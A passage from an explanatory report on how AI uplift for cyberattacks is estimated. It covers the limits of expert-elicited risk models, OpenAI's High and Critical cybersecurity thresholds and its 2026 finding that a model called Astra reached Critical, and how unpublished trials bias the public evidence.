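In two scenarios, top-level espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, expected harm fell. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates without AI, which removed some extreme outcomes and lowered the average. The fall is therefore weak evidence that AI makes these attacks less harmful.

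All nine models leave out defenders adopting AI, assume attackers can get round every safeguard, and treat each step as a complete success or failure. They also work poorly for new kinds of attack. If nobody carries out an attack today, the number of attackers is zero, and multiplying it by any increase still gives zero. The method is therefore least useful where AI removes a barrier completely, and those cases may matter most.

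Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They defend risk modeling partly because trials can't replace it, since nobody can run a realistic trial with elite state hackers and a trial can measure only existing AI models. That is a good reason to build risk models, but better evidence for their estimates would have to come from trials or records of attacks.

### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

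AI companies have to make decisions before such evidence exists. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability thresholds, High for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical for models that could create unprecedented ones. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. An internal safety group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision.

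For cybersecurity, either of two conditions is enough to reach each threshold:

| Threshold | First condition | Second condition |
|---|---|---|
| High | Develops working zero-day attacks on well-defended systems from a distance | Meaningfully helps with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites |
| Critical | Develops zero-day exploits of all severity levels for many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help | Plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal |

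The wording for High comes from a December 2025 OpenAI post. SC Media's *OpenAI lays out its plan for major advances in AI cybersecurity features* summarises the threshold a little differently, as automating whole operations or the discovery and exploitation of significant flaws. Neither threshold specifies a benchmark or a score, so OpenAI has to judge what its test results mean. The High condition about meaningful help is a claim about uplift, which a test of the model alone can support only indirectly.

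In December 2025, OpenAI began planning as though each new model could reach the High threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, after more tests, it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

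Bounded tasks and expert assessments both contributed to that conclusion. Astra's scores on ExploitBench and the newer browser flaws showed that it could exploit known flaws, but the Critical threshold is about unknown ones, so the scores were more useful as a warning than as proof. The expert-led tests were closer to what the threshold describes, because Astra had to find flaws that nobody had described to it.

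Because tests are imperfect, it makes sense to act when they can't rule out a danger, since a false alarm usually does less harm than releasing a dangerous model unprotected. But "many" and "hardened" are open to interpretation, and the company that decides what they mean also profits from the release. Outside tests, such as AISI's on Zero Energy, provide some check.

### Results that nobody publishes

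The public record also depends on which results researchers and companies release. Of the 16 trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed in interviews in mid-2025, nine were public, four were under review and three were unlikely ever to be published. Only one person from an AI company agreed to an interview despite repeated requests, so the share of unpublished trials inside companies could be higher.

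A few missing trials can change the average result. Suppose 13 published trials found an average uplift of 5 percentage points. If three unpublished trials each found an uplift of 30 points, the average of all 16 would be nearly 10. If the three found no uplift, it would be about 4.

The direction of the bias depends on why results are missing. Security concerns are most likely to hold back trials that found a large uplift, which would make the public evidence too reassuring. A company might also withhold a result that would embarrass it. But researchers may not bother to publish a trial that found no effect, which would make AI look more helpful than it is. For the most dangerous abilities, security concerns probably matter more.

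Published trials can also leave out details that could greatly change what an uplift figure means. One interviewee complained that companies often don't state, in the documents they release with their models, whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned something complex.

Bounded tasks reduce this problem because outsiders can run public benchmarks on any model they can use. But they have to wait until a company gives them access, and companies choose which internal scores to release. OpenAI's August warning about Astra came almost a month before the model's release, but it included no scores. The public record therefore tends to lag behind what the leading companies know.

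Researchers can negotiate the right to publish before they start a trial, but those who depend on a company for access to its models may have little bargaining power. A public register of trials would help even if some results had to stay secret. It could list each trial's start date, size and main measure of success, so readers would at least know how many results were missing.
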